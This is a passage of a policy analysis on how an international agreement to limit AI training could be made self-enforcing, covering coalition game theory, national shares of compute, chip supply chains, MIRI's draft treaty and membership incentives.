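Governments that would refuse inspectors can also refuse to join an agreement, and nobody has the authority to make them join. An AI agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it. The economist Scott Barrett made the same assumption when he modelled environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and he found that they achieve little when many countries share a resource.

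### When a group holds together

An agreement passes Barrett's test if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* traces the test to a 1983 theory of cartels and adds that members must also do better together than they would with no cooperation.

Suppose ten identical countries could each limit their training runs. Restraint costs a country c and gives every country b, including itself, by making a catastrophe less likely. If b is smaller than c, no country restrains itself alone. A group of k countries acting in their joint interest will do so if

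kb ≥ c

because each member's restraint is then worth more to the group than it costs. With c = 1 and b = 0.4, two members aren't enough (0.8) but three are (1.2).

| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

A group of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the leaver would lose its gain of 0.2. In a group of four, the other three would continue if one member left, so the leaver could benefit from their restraint without restraining itself. Countries outside the group of three stay out for the same reason. The ten countries together gain 9 from the stable group, compared with 30 if they all took part.

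A bigger group can be stable, but only when each country's restraint is worth less. If b were 0.11, all ten countries would join, and each would gain just 0.1.

Real treaties are larger than the simple model predicts. Environmental agreements have 25 members on average, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Some of these agreements may require little beyond what members would have done anyway, and the model leaves out payments and trade measures.

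The model may also describe AI badly because it assumes that each country's restraint helps a little. If one unrestrained country could endanger everyone, the others' restraint might achieve almost nothing until that country joined. Suppose three countries could each pose this danger, and each gives up 1 by holding back but gains 1.2 only if all three do. None of them would leave the agreement, since leaving would end it, but any of them could prevent it from starting.

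This is the trust dilemma with more players, and it is easier to solve than free-riding. States find it relatively easy to coordinate but hard to enforce cooperation, according to a summary of Barrett's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016). David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, compares an AI coalition to a defensive alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if the governments agree that they face one.

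### Unequal shares of compute

An agreement among a small group of countries can cover most of the compute, because countries hold very unequal amounts of it. In the 2025 dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers only part of the world's total, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance and China about 15%.

Suppose that restraint by every country would be worth 9 to each of them, and that each country contributes to this value in proportion to its compute. Restraint costs a country 0.1 for each percentage point of the world's compute it holds, so it costs the United States 7.5 and China 1.5. An agreement between the two would cover 90% of the compute and be worth 8.1 to every country. After costs, the United States would gain 0.6 and China 6.6. Both would prefer to stay, because neither would restrain itself alone and the agreement would end if either left.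 If ten countries had equal shares of compute and the other values were the same, a stable agreement would also have two members, but it would cover only 20% of the compute.

If V is 6, the agreement is worth 5.4 to each country, but the country with the most compute gives up the most to join. After subtracting what each gives up, China still gains 3.9, while the United States loses 2.1 and would need compensation. President Trump's objection that restraint would make the United States lose its lead fits this case.

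Compute shares matter less if a small share is enough for a dangerous training run, which depends on the threshold. In the earlier examples, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP took 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP took 290 chips over the same period. Few countries could break the higher limit without outside help, but dozens could probably break the lower one, so a stricter limit needs more members.

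### Who trains, supplies and hosts

| Role | Main countries | If they stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Training leading models | United States, China | Either could carry on alone and defeat the agreement |
| Making advanced AI chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | New chips could reach outsiders uncounted |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) | Outsiders would find it easier to build AI chips |
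| Making the most advanced chip-printing machines | Netherlands (ASML) | An outsider could build its own chip factories over several years |
| Hosting large data centres | United States and China, then countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia | A smaller host would weaken the agreement, and could defeat it if it could buy chips freely |

Only the United States and China clearly must take part at the start. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If both countries paused, the next competitor would need "a couple of years" to catch up. Both estimates are rough, and the AI Futures Project puts the first at about a year.

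Taiwan's participation is nearly as important for any agreement that relies on counting chips, but Beijing considers the island part of China and would object to its signing as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT either, yet it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

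Suppliers also determine how much it matters if a host country stays out of the agreement. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a host that can't buy replacements will gradually lose its computing power. However, better algorithms could make up for this. If they improved threefold a year, as in the earlier example, then after two years the host's chips could train a model that would need nine times as many chips today. An embargo would therefore delay the host for much longer if the members also kept new methods from spreading.

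A rich country outside the agreement could also hire researchers who lost their jobs because of a pause. The MIRI draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The country would need to attract only a small fraction of them. After the Cold War, governments dealt with a similar risk by funding a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

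### Three possible groups

| | United States and China alone | US-China core with suppliers and hosts | Group without one or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies | Each inspects the other | The core countries inspect each other and the rest, with help from a common body | Members inspect each other, probably through a common body |
| Who sees the findings | The two governments | The core sees everything, and others see what it shares | All members, if the body reports to them equally |
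| How fast an outsider could catch up | Perhaps a couple of years | Longer, if it cannot buy chips or copy methods | Six months to a year if China is outside. The United States is already ahead |

An agreement between the United States and China alone would be the simplest to negotiate and the quickest to change. In Gan's main example, a pause could last up to about two years, so the two countries might manage a short pause without anyone else. They could not count on managing a ten-year pause alone. Other governments would also have to take their word that both were complying.

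Adding suppliers and hosts would let inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Suppliers might also be able to punish a violator by stopping deliveries. China would have reason to doubt that this threat applied equally to both sides. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and ASML depends on American components, so they would find it much harder to cut off the United States than China.

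Without the United States, other countries could do little about the most advanced models except withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the Americans, and their own dependence on the United States makes that unlikely. If China were missing instead, an American-led group could pause only briefly before losing its lead. A group without either would hold about a tenth of the compute in the 2025 dataset. It could develop inspection methods and rules for the two powers to adopt later, but it couldn't restrain the race between them.

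### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed design for a coalition is the draft that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it is based on the belief that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. A single country outside the agreement could therefore make it fail, so the design aims for worldwide membership under American and Chinese leadership.

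The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models if that training exceeds 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. (The commentary on this article instead describes these runs as requiring a report but no approval.) The draft does not restrict smaller runs.

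The rules on chips are meant to make these limits enforceable. Within 120 days, each member must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. It must also update its list of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The paper calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow for most banned training. It acknowledges that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

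An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, runs the agreement by consensus and pays for it. A technical body coordinates inspections and shares all its findings with the two governments, which also use their own intelligence agencies. The Council can invite other members to its discussions and share sensitive information with them.

Non-members can't normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, though they may rent monitored chips in member countries. If a non-member appears to be developing superintelligence, members may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres.

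A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either of the two leading members could veto an inspection of its own sites. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. This is a serious gap in the design. Routine monitoring and national intelligence would continue, but if they raised a suspicion that one country refused to resolve, the other would have to choose between waiting and attacking, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Letting each Council member order a fixed number of inspections of the other would fix this, but it would expose both to more spying.

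The other members have a different reason to object, because the Council can amend the agreement without their consent. Leaving would also be very expensive. A country must give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. For South Korea or the Netherlands, that could mean losing one of its most important industries. This penalty makes countries less likely to leave but also less likely to join, and it would be hard to impose on the United States or China.

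The low training threshold creates more work for inspectors and more resistance from business. The authors count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, which is too expensive for most hobbyists but affordable for many companies and universities. The authors chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be and because algorithms may improve.

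The threat of force is least convincing against nuclear-armed non-members, which could include Russia or India. Only members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The authors want the threat written down because they think ambiguity would weaken deterrence. They point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT and that North Korea did so after leaving it. The NPT survived those failures, but on MIRI's assumptions a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

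An earlier version of MIRI's plan relied on a more centralised international authority, whereas the 2025 draft leaves most verification to the United States and China. The annotations to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advise against taking smaller steps first. The 2025 draft adds a staged path that begins with joint declarations and voluntary transparency, then moves to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

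The version published in July 2026 keeps the same thresholds but concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. It also responds to the objection that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. The authors accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think uncontrolled development is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They acknowledge that the plan would give up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

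### What could draw countries in

Benefits reserved for members can overcome free-riding. In the example with ten identical countries, an outsider that joined would give up 1 and gain only 0.4 from its own restraint. If membership also brought chips or other benefits worth at least 0.6, joining would be worthwhile, and all ten countries could form a stable group.

The Montreal Protocol used trade in this way, barring members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members and later from importing products such as refrigerators that contained them. The treaty could enter into force only after at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first countries to sign did not risk acting alone. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed to set up a fund to help with the costs.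 Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, though the trade measures were not the only reason, since companies were also developing affordable substitutes.

Chips could be an even stronger incentive, because outsiders have few other places to buy them. The MIRI draft lets members buy AI chips by default but requires the Council's unanimous approval for sales of chip-making equipment, since a country could join, build factories and then leave. Selling chips carries a similar risk. China would value an end to American chip controls, but the extra chips would also shorten the time it needed for a breakout. The offer would be safer if inspectors could monitor the chips from the day they arrived.

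Countries could also share technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a leader and a follower racing towards a transformative form of AI. Under their deal, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, both return to the race.

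A deal in which the leading country shares with the follower may work only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a follower that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is two discoveries, both countries accept the deal. If it is three or more, the leader sees too little threat to share. If losing the race would harm a country much less, the leader refuses to share at any gap, so higher stakes make cooperation easier in this example.

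Sharing technology can persuade a follower to stop racing even when payments would fail. A leader that paid the follower to stop would keep advancing until the follower was no longer a threat, and could then stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the money. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

Some of these deals survive even when one country can't observe the other. A follower may decide against secret research because it is expensive, could cause an accident that exposes the research, and would partly duplicate what the leader will share. When the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals. But if the leader has nothing new to share because its research went badly, the follower can't tell bad luck from cheating, and the deal may collapse.

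Stafford and Trager see the NPT as a real example. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to an American-Soviet draft that only banned the spread of these weapons. The final text of 1968 also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. The effect of that help is disputed. Some research that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, while one study found that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely.

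The model fits a mutual limit on AI training poorly in one respect, because only the follower holds back. If both countries had paused, sharing advanced training methods would shorten the response window. Safety knowledge is better to share, as long as it doesn't also make AI models more capable. It would lower the risk of accidents that harm both countries, so the leader would benefit from sharing it.

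The leader could also let members use its models over a network without revealing how they work. This would protect its methods, but the leader could cut off access at any time. Network access, like a payment, would therefore be a weak guarantee for a country that had given up its own research to get it.
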